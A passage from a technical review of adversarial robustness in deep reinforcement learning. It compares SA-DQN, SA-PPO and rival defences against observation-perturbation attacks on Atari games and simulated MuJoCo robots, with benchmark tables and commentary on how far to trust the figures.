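Despite that zero, an attacker may not be able to stop the agent from scoring, because the list may include actions that no allowed frame would trigger. The test also bounds each action's Q-value separately, which is looser than bounding the differences between them, as SA-DQN does. The agent's true worst-case score on RoadRunner is therefore between 0 and about 44,300.

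An agent's true worst-case reward may be far below its reward under a PGD attack. Oikarinen and colleagues tested an agent trained without robustness training using A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy network directly. It scored 34,420 on RoadRunner and 31,040 under PGD, but the bounds certified none of its actions and its greedy worst-case reward was 0. They suggest that it scored well under PGD because its network has max-pooling layers, which make it less sensitive to many small changes, and because A3C's more random training prepares an agent for occasional wrong moves.

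PGD is also a fairly crude attack, because it searches for a frame that changes the agent's action, whether or not the new action is worse. Attacks sometimes raised an agent's score slightly, which can happen when the agent's original choice wasn't the best one.

### Rivals at the same radius

Later training methods avoided most of SA-DQN's loss on Freeway, so robustness at this radius does not require a loss that large. The table gives the reward under PGD at ε = 1/255 and the certification rate. The first two rows come from Oikarinen and colleagues, who retested SA-DQN alongside their own RADIAL agents. The CAR-DQN results come from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*.

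| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN with bounds | 21.0 / 1.000 | 30.0 / 1.000 | 1,237.0 / 0.976 | 44,300 / 0.602 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 0.894 | 33.35 / 0.998 | 1,349.5 / 0.981 | 44,445 / 0.994 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 / 0.985 | 33.2 / 0.981 | 1,356.5 / 0.969 | 48,230 / 0.947 |

A higher certification rate doesn't necessarily mean a better agent. On Freeway, SA-DQN has the highest rate but the lowest score. An agent that ignored the screen could have a rate of 1.000 and still play badly. The rate is more informative on RoadRunner, where RADIAL-DQN's greedy worst-case reward was 45,770 and SA-DQN's was 0.

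A version of CAR-DQN that used PGD instead of bounds scored about 45,000 on RoadRunner under attack, more than twice what SA-DQN with PGD had scored in 2020. PGD's gradient search can therefore train a robust agent in this game, at least against the attacks in that test, and SA-DQN's poor result was probably due partly to its loss or its code as well as the search. Training CAR-DQN with PGD still gave weaker robustness overall than training it with bounds, and the certification rate remained low.

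### Larger changes to the frame

SA-DQN's training and certificates cover changes of at most one brightness step. Two groups tested its resistance to larger changes. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, attacked SA-DQN agents with PGD at radii from 0.01 to 0.05 (2.55 to 12.75 brightness steps). In the table, the rows for 0, 1, 3 and 5 steps come from Oikarinen and colleagues, and the others come from Sun, Gao and Weng.

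| Largest change per pixel, in steps of 1/255 | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 45,870 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 44,300 |
| 2.55 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 28,580 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 30.05 | 20,170 |
| 5 | −19.75 | 27.65 | 3,350 |
| 5.1 | −19.4 | 27.2 | 3,240 |
| 7.65 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 780 |
| 12.75 | −21.0 | 18.8 | 100 |

The two sets of results agree closely, which would be expected if both groups tested the trained agents that Zhang and colleagues released.

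SA-DQN agents resist attacks somewhat beyond the training radius, but how far depends on the game. On Bank Heist, which only Oikarinen and colleagues tested, SA-DQN scored 1,130 at a radius of five steps, a loss of 9%. On RoadRunner it lost more than half its reward at three steps. The Pong agent had a perfect score at three steps but lost almost every point at five, even though all its actions were certified at one step. Ordinary DQN agents scored the minimum in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner at 2.55 steps, the smallest radius in the 2024 tests.

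RADIAL-DQN, which also trained for a radius of one step, held up better. At five steps it still scored 21 on Pong and 23,820 on RoadRunner. But at 12.75 steps it also lost every point at Pong and scored only 620 on RoadRunner.

SA-DQN scored around 20 on Freeway at the largest radii, but the attack may have left it walking without responding to traffic rather than still avoiding cars. In one of the 2024 tests, Sun and colleagues added heavy random noise to the frames that other robust agents received. Two of these agents averaged exactly 22.2 both without an attack and at every PGD radius, as would an agent that ignored the traffic and kept walking.

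The same paper tested PA-AD, an attack that uses a second reinforcement-learning agent to decide which way to push the victim's policy. Other researchers had found it very effective against robots. At 12.75 steps, it cut SA-DQN's scores to −21 on Pong, 21 on Freeway and 2,640 on RoadRunner. Plain PGD lowered the Freeway and RoadRunner scores further, so PA-AD was no improvement over PGD in these tests.

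SA-DQN also performed poorly under random noise much larger than its training radius. In Pong, the agent acted on its average response to many copies of each frame, all with added noise of standard deviation 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. It lost every point even without an attack. On RoadRunner, with half as much noise, SA-DQN scored 18,520, while an ordinary DQN agent scored 29,640. Resistance to small adversarial changes evidently doesn't carry over to large random ones, and in this case the penalty may have made the agent more sensitive to them.

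Sun and colleagues built their own agents that use such noise. Their S-DQN passes noisy copies of each frame through a network that removes the noise, then takes the action selected for most of the copies. Under an attack designed for noisy agents, the version built on RADIAL-DQN scored 20.8 on Pong and 13,020 on RoadRunner at 12.75 steps. Without an attack, it scored 39,380 on RoadRunner, compared with 46,680 for SA-DQN.

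### One agent per game

The 2020 Atari results come from a single trained agent for each game and method. The researchers reported repeated training runs for their robots but not for Atari, where one run with bounds took about 50 hours. The reported spread for Atari is across 50 episodes of the same agent, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

Later measurements suggest that the method's certification rate is not stable. For SA-DQN with bounds on RoadRunner at ε = 1/255, the rate was 0.475 in 2020, 0.602 in a 2021 retest by Oikarinen and colleagues, and 0.819 in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. Differences between agents, test episodes or bounding methods could each explain part of this variation. Scores under PGD were much steadier, at 44,732 in 2020 and 44,300 in the retest.

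The 2025 paper also plots training curves over five random seeds. On Bank Heist, SA-DQN's natural reward fell noticeably during training, and its reward under PGD tended to fall too. The paper attributes this to a conflict between the robustness objective and the ordinary loss, which is consistent with their opposing effects on the scale of the Q-values. Final scores may not show such a decline, because the program that tests the released agents loads the best saved version of the network by default, if there is one, and that may not be the last version.

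### Changes that a pixel limit does not cover

All these tests limit how much each pixel may change, but an attacker who controls the image has no reason to stay within that limit. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many defences look strong only because such attacks can barely alter what an image shows. In their example of a car approaching a crossing, PGD with a radius of 15/255 covers the camera image in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they are.

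Their attack, SHIFT, replaces the frame with a realistic false one made by a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The attacker first trains the model on ordinary play to learn which frames plausibly follow a given history. During the attack, the victim's Q-values steer the model towards frames that lead the victim to a bad action in the true state, while a second network steers it away from frames that look unnatural. One version of SHIFT keeps most of the true scene but removes, say, the pedestrian. The other shows the agent a consistent but imaginary sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing.

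SHIFT cut rewards by more than half in various environments. Sun and colleagues report that it can break all known defences, and they list the SA-MDP approach behind SA-DQN among them. This is consistent with SA-DQN's certificates, which cover only frames inside B(s). Erasing a bright car from a dark road in Freeway changes some pixels by a large part of the brightness range, far more than 1/255. Raising ε to cover such changes wouldn't help, because the box would then contain frames that show entirely different traffic, and an agent that acted the same way on all of them could not play the game.

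## What happened to agents trained this way on simulated robots?

Bound propagation can prove that a game-playing agent's action won't change, but a robot's torques nearly always shift a little when its readings do. Tests on robots therefore measure how much an attacker can reduce the reward. Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on three walking robots in the MuJoCo simulator. Hopper's observation has 11 readings, Walker2d's has 17 and Humanoid's has 376. The perturbation radius was 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d.

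These robots earn reward for moving forward and staying upright. An episode ends after 1,000 steps or when the robot falls, so a low score usually means an early fall.

### Five attacks, two of them new

The simplest of the five attacks adds random noise. Another, the critic attack, uses the value network from the agent's own training to search B(s) for the observation with the lowest predicted return. This is a poor target because an observation with a low predicted return may still lead the agent to take an action that is harmless in the true state. A Hopper agent trained by SA-PPO with SGLD had an average return of 3,666 under this attack, slightly more than its 3,523 without an attack.

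Zhang and colleagues therefore designed two attacks that don't need the agent's value network. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses SA-PPO's SGLD search to change the trained agent's action as much as possible, whether or not the new action is worse.

Robust Sarsa does take the cost of an action into account. The attacker first watches the finished agent and trains a new critic to predict the return of any action a in any state s, by minimizing

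Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ × Σ max [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first sum is a temporal-difference error that uses the action a′ the agent took next. The maximum in the second sum is over actions â very close to a, so this sum penalizes a critic whose prediction changes sharply when the action barely changes. Such changes would point the attack in misleading directions. Bound propagation, which the defence also uses, gives an upper bound on the maximum. The attacker then follows the gradient to a false observation ŝ that lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)), the critic's predicted return when the agent is in the true state s but acts on ŝ.

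The smoothness term made the attack much stronger on Hopper, where an ordinary PPO agent scored 779 under attack with the term and 2,757 without it. Humanoid was an exception, where the attack worked better without the term and the ordinary agent scored 716 rather than 1,036.

The fifth attack combines Robust Sarsa and MAD in one loss. The researchers tried several weightings of the two parts and kept the most damaging one.

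### The 2020 results

Each entry in the table gives the natural reward and then the lowest average reward under any of the five attacks.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Adversarial training, half the steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| SA-PPO with SGLD | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
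| SA-PPO with bounds | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

SA-PPO raised the lowest reward under attack on every robot, but only the Humanoid agent came close to withstanding the attacks. With SGLD training, the Humanoid agent kept 92% of its natural reward, the Walker2d agent 50% and the Hopper agent 40%. The ordinary agents kept 17% to 23%.

Robust Sarsa, alone or combined with MAD, did the most damage to all the SA-PPO agents. MAD alone lowered the bound-trained Hopper agent's reward only from 3,704 to 3,443. One would expect this, because the penalty limits the size of a shift in the torques regardless of how much the shift reduces reward. Some small shifts reduce reward much more than others, and Robust Sarsa searches for those.

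The table shows results for one agent per method and robot, averaged over 50 episodes. PPO's results vary a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues also trained at least 15 agents with each setting and attacked all of them. The median and both quartiles of the agents' lowest rewards under attack were higher for SA-PPO than for ordinary PPO. This is better evidence than the Atari results, which come from a single agent per game.

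### Why did searching beat bounding?

On all three simulated robots, agents trained with a gradient search withstood attacks better than agents trained with bounds, even though only the bounds give a guarantee. On Atari, the agents trained with bounds did better.

Part of the reason may be that the search is easier here. SGLD searches over at most 376 readings, compared with 7,056 pixels in an Atari frame, and the policy network has only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The bounds also overstate the worst case, so training with them may make the policy less responsive than it needs to be. The overestimate is probably largest on Humanoid, where each first-layer neuron adds up 376 uncertain readings. Humanoid also shows the widest reward gap between the two versions.

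Limiting the size of a shift in the policy also doesn't guarantee reward. On Hopper, the bound-trained agent earned more reward under the MAD attack than the SGLD-trained one (3,443 against 2,997) but less under Robust Sarsa. None of the five attacks searches exhaustively, so the test can't show whether the bounds ruled out harmful observations that gradient searches would miss.

The smaller gaps could be due to chance. A difference of 179 points between two individual Hopper agents is weak evidence that one method is better, and no method was consistently best in the DDPG experiments described below.

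### A better walker without any attack

The penalty raised Humanoid's natural reward from 5,271 to 6,624 with SGLD and to 6,401 with bound propagation. Training curves over at least 15 runs show the same advantage, so the gain isn't due to a single unusually good agent.

In Humanoid, an agent earns 5 points per step just for staying upright, or 5,000 over a full episode. The ordinary agent averaged only a little more than that, with a standard deviation of 1,074 between episodes, so it probably fell in some of them. The bonus also helps explain the high score under attack, because an agent that walks badly but doesn't fall keeps most of its reward.

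Ordinary PPO was hard to train on this robot. With settings that others had tuned for PPO and published, it scored only about 2,000 after 10 million steps. Zhang and colleagues searched again and found lower learning rates that raised the score to about 5,000. SA-PPO scored well with both the published settings and the new ones, which suggests that the penalty makes training less sensitive to the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues also mention a concurrent method that applied virtual adversarial training to continuous control to improve generalization rather than to resist attacks.

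The benefit doesn't extend to every robot. In the researchers' tests a year later, SA-PPO's natural reward on HalfCheetah was 3,632, about half of ordinary PPO's 7,117. On the four-legged Ant, it was 4,292, compared with PPO's 5,687.

### What the certified limits mean

For agents trained with bounds, Zhang and colleagues also computed a guaranteed limit on the KL divergence that any allowed observation could cause, averaged over the states the agent visited. The last two rows show SA-PPO's limits converted into limits on the total variation distance, using the two formulas from the section on SA-PPO.

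| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL limit, ordinary PPO | 32.2 | 31.6 | 925,140 |
| KL limit, SA-PPO with bounds | 0.123 | 0.098 | 3.53 |
| Total variation by Pinsker's inequality | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.33 (uninformative) |
| Total variation by the exact Gaussian formula | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The limits for the ordinary agents are too large to be useful. Two distributions with a KL divergence of 32 hardly overlap, and Humanoid's limit would correspond to a shift of about 1,360 standard deviations. The limits are this large mostly because the bounds are loose. The MAD attack, which searches for the largest shift, lowered the ordinary Walker2d agent's reward only from 4,620 to 4,469.

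SA-PPO cut the limit on Humanoid's KL divergence by a factor of about 262,000, to 3.53, but under Pinsker's inequality that still allows any total variation. The exact formula lowers the limit on total variation to 0.82, which rules out very little. That divergence, spread evenly over Humanoid's 17 joints, lets every mean torque shift by 0.64 standard deviations at once. Under Hopper's own limit, the equivalent shift for its three joints is 0.29 standard deviations.

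The limits on Hopper and Walker2d are informative about actions but not about reward, because the corrected Theorem 5 gives a meaningful bound at γ = 0.99 only when the average total variation is below 0.01. The limits also don't rank the robots by how much reward they lose. Humanoid has by far the loosest limit but lost 27% of its reward under the worst attack, while Hopper lost 67%. How easily a robot recovers from a slightly wrong torque seems to matter more than how far the torque can shift, and Hopper has little room for error because it has only one leg.

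### The same penalty with DDPG

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DDPG on five tasks and reported results for the median agent of 11 training runs. The lowest reward under attack rose on all five. On Ant it rose from 142 to 2,007 with SGLD and 1,820 with bounds, and on Walker2d from 790 to 1,210 with SGLD and 1,986 with bounds. The bounds did best on InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole. The agent trained with bounds kept the full 1,000 points under every attack, while the SGLD version fell to 423 and ordinary DDPG to 92. Natural reward also rose on Ant, and on Walker2d it rose from 1,870 to 4,540 with bounds.

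Those last gains start from a low base. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes DDPG as inadequate on its four MuJoCo benchmarks, and an ordinary PPO agent got nearly four times as much reward on Ant as the ordinary DDPG agent did.

### Attackers that learn

MAD and Robust Sarsa choose each false observation separately. A smarter attacker might do less damage now in order to steer the robot into a position it can't recover from. Finding the best such attacker for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem (see the theory section). Zhang, Chen and colleagues turned this into a practical attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), and later papers call it SA-RL.

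The attacker is a second neural network, trained with PPO. At each step it receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation, which the program limits so that the altered observation stays inside B(s). The attacker doesn't need access to the robot's weights, because it learns by trial and error with the robot as part of its environment.

Earlier attacks had made ordinary agents stop or fall, but the learned attacker made some of them run backwards. It cut an ordinary Ant agent's reward from 5,687 to −872 and a HalfCheetah agent's from 7,117 to −661. SA-PPO agents did far better in the results that Zhang and colleagues published with their code. Their reward fell from 4,292 to 2,511 in Ant, from 3,632 to 3,028 in HalfCheetah, from 4,487 to 2,908 in Walker2d and from 3,705 to only 1,076 in Hopper. These figures are for the median agents of 21 training runs, each under the strongest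 of six kinds of attack.

The natural rewards of the Hopper and Walker2d agents almost exactly match those of the bound-trained agents from 2020, so they may be the same agents. If so, the Walker2d result is odd, because the 2020 attacks had already reduced that agent's reward to 2,076. Different handling of random actions could explain the discrepancy. The "strongest attack" in such a table is only the strongest one the researchers found, so the true worst case may be lower.

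The 2021 paper argues that a smoothness penalty can't remove every weakness. Its example is an agent in a small grid that stores its policy in a table instead of a neural network. An attacker who can shift the observed position by one cell repeatedly leads the agent into a trap. The SA penalty could push the policy towards the same action in neighbouring cells, but a safe policy also has to choose a route that leaves room for mistakes. The robust policy the researchers computed for this grid uses the history of observations.

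Their remedy, ATLA, alternates between training the agent and training an attacker. The most robust version gives the agent a memory and keeps the SA penalty. Under the strongest attack, it scored 3,765 on Ant, 5,058 on HalfCheetah, 1,772 on Hopper and 3,663 on Walker2d, all higher than SA-PPO's scores.

PA-AD, which had no advantage over PGD on Atari, came out later the same year in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021). It learns only to choose how the robot's action should change, then uses a gradient search to find an observation that produces the change. This is much easier than learning to choose observations directly when a robot has many readings, but the attacker needs the robot's network. The paper reports that PA-AD beat SA-RL in most cases, with the clearest advantage on Ant, and was the strongest attack against robustly trained agents.

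### The 2026 sweep

The performance of learned attackers is sensitive to their settings, and a badly tuned attacker makes any defence look good. Andam and colleagues therefore trained 2,328 attackers for every method and robot: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust Sarsa. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. The attackers covered 776 different settings, each run with three random seeds. Every attacker played 1,000 episodes, and the whole evaluation took about 33,000 processor-hours.

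The table gives the reward without an attack and the lowest reward under any of the three kinds of attack. The radius was 0.15 for HalfCheetah and the usual value for the other two robots.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
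| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

SA-PPO's robustness varied widely between robots. Under attack, it kept 77% of its reward on HalfCheetah but only 7% on Walker2d, where its natural reward (the reward without an attack) was among the highest. RaC-SA, which adjusts the weight of the same penalty during training, did much better on those two robots, but on Hopper it gave up more than a third of the natural reward and was no more robust.

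On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, combining the SA penalty with another method worked better than using either alone. Adding the penalty raised RADIAL's lowest reward on Walker2d from 543 to 3,977 and WocaR's from 185 to 4,444. Agents trained with WocaR alone ran backwards on HalfCheetah under attack, although their natural reward was high.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that previous work had added the SA loss to other methods, and it tests each of its six methods without that addition. When a published version of WocaR beats SA-PPO in an older comparison, part of its advantage may therefore come from the added SA loss.

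The sweep also suggests that, with enough tuning, the 2020 attack Robust Sarsa is about as dangerous as its learned successors. Across all eight methods in the study, Robust Sarsa did the most damage in 13 of the 24 combinations of method and robot, SA-RL in 8 and PA-AD in 3. Robust Sarsa had the fewest attackers and the shortest training, and the researchers had already used 40 Robust Sarsa attackers to screen out weak agents.

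### How far to trust these numbers

For the sweep, Andam and colleagues reported only the agent that did best in the full evaluation among those that passed the screening. Each row is therefore close to the best result that a search over settings could find, not a typical one. The published scores are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the same attackers used to choose the winners. RaC-SA had a further advantage over SA-PPO because it had more settings to choose from.

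The spreads are also wide. On Walker2d, SA-PPO's lowest score is 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097, and RaC-SA's is 3,866 with a standard deviation of 1,335. These scores are interquartile means, which exclude the best and worst quarter of episodes. If 80% of episodes gave 400 points and 20% gave 5,500, the interquartile mean would be 400, the ordinary average 1,420 and the standard deviation 2,040. SA-PPO's robot may therefore have walked quite well in a minority of episodes, and its ordinary average could be several times 401.

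The sweep doesn't include ordinary PPO, so it can't show how much SA-PPO gains over no defence. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* makes that comparison with a smaller set of attacks. It reports the median of 17 agents per method under six kinds of attack, including SA-RL and PA-AD. The lowest reward for ordinary PPO was 79 on Hopper, 336 on Walker2d, −213 on HalfCheetah and −3,107 on Ant. SA-PPO was well above that on every robot.

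The next table sets its SA-PPO results beside those of the other tests.

| Test of SA-PPO | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, one agent trained with bounds | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | not tested | not tested |
| 2021, median of 21 agents | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| *On the Tension*, median of 17 agents | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
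| 2026 sweep, selected agent | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 | not tested |

On Hopper, SA-PPO kept about a third of its reward regardless of who trained the agent or how many attackers they used. The Ant results also agree fairly well.

The results for Walker2d are the least settled. In the median test, SA-PPO earned 2,775 under Robust Sarsa and 3,356 under SA-RL, and only PA-AD brought its reward down to 997. Without PA-AD, this agent would have looked fairly robust. Across the tests, agents with higher natural reward also have lower attack reward, possibly because they were trained with a weaker penalty. The choice of κ may therefore explain much of the disagreement, especially since Andam and colleagues selected for natural reward first.

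On HalfCheetah, the selected agent from 2026 did much better under attack than the median agent, even though it faced far more attackers. Agents trained with the same method can differ this much, which suggests that a user should train several and attack each before relying on one.

The median test also includes two methods that train directly on attacked observations. The first maximizes the return under the strongest attacker it can find, which badly damaged ordinary performance. Its HalfCheetah agent earned 1,412 without an attack, against 4,780 for SA-PPO. The second, BAR-PPO, uses SGLD to find the observations that shift the policy most in KL divergence, as SA-PPO can, but trains the agent to earn reward under those observations. Its lowest rewards were 1,340 on Hopper, 2,699 on Walker2d, 3,181 on HalfCheetah and 2,825 on Ant. The gain over SA-PPO is small on Hopper and large on Walker2d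 and HalfCheetah, where some of the small policy shifts that SA-PPO still allows evidently reduce reward a great deal.

All these results use the same radius for every reading, although a real robot may measure a joint's angle much more precisely than its speed. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) gives each reading its own radius, which can change with the state, and tests SA-PPO against four attackers adapted to these varying radii.
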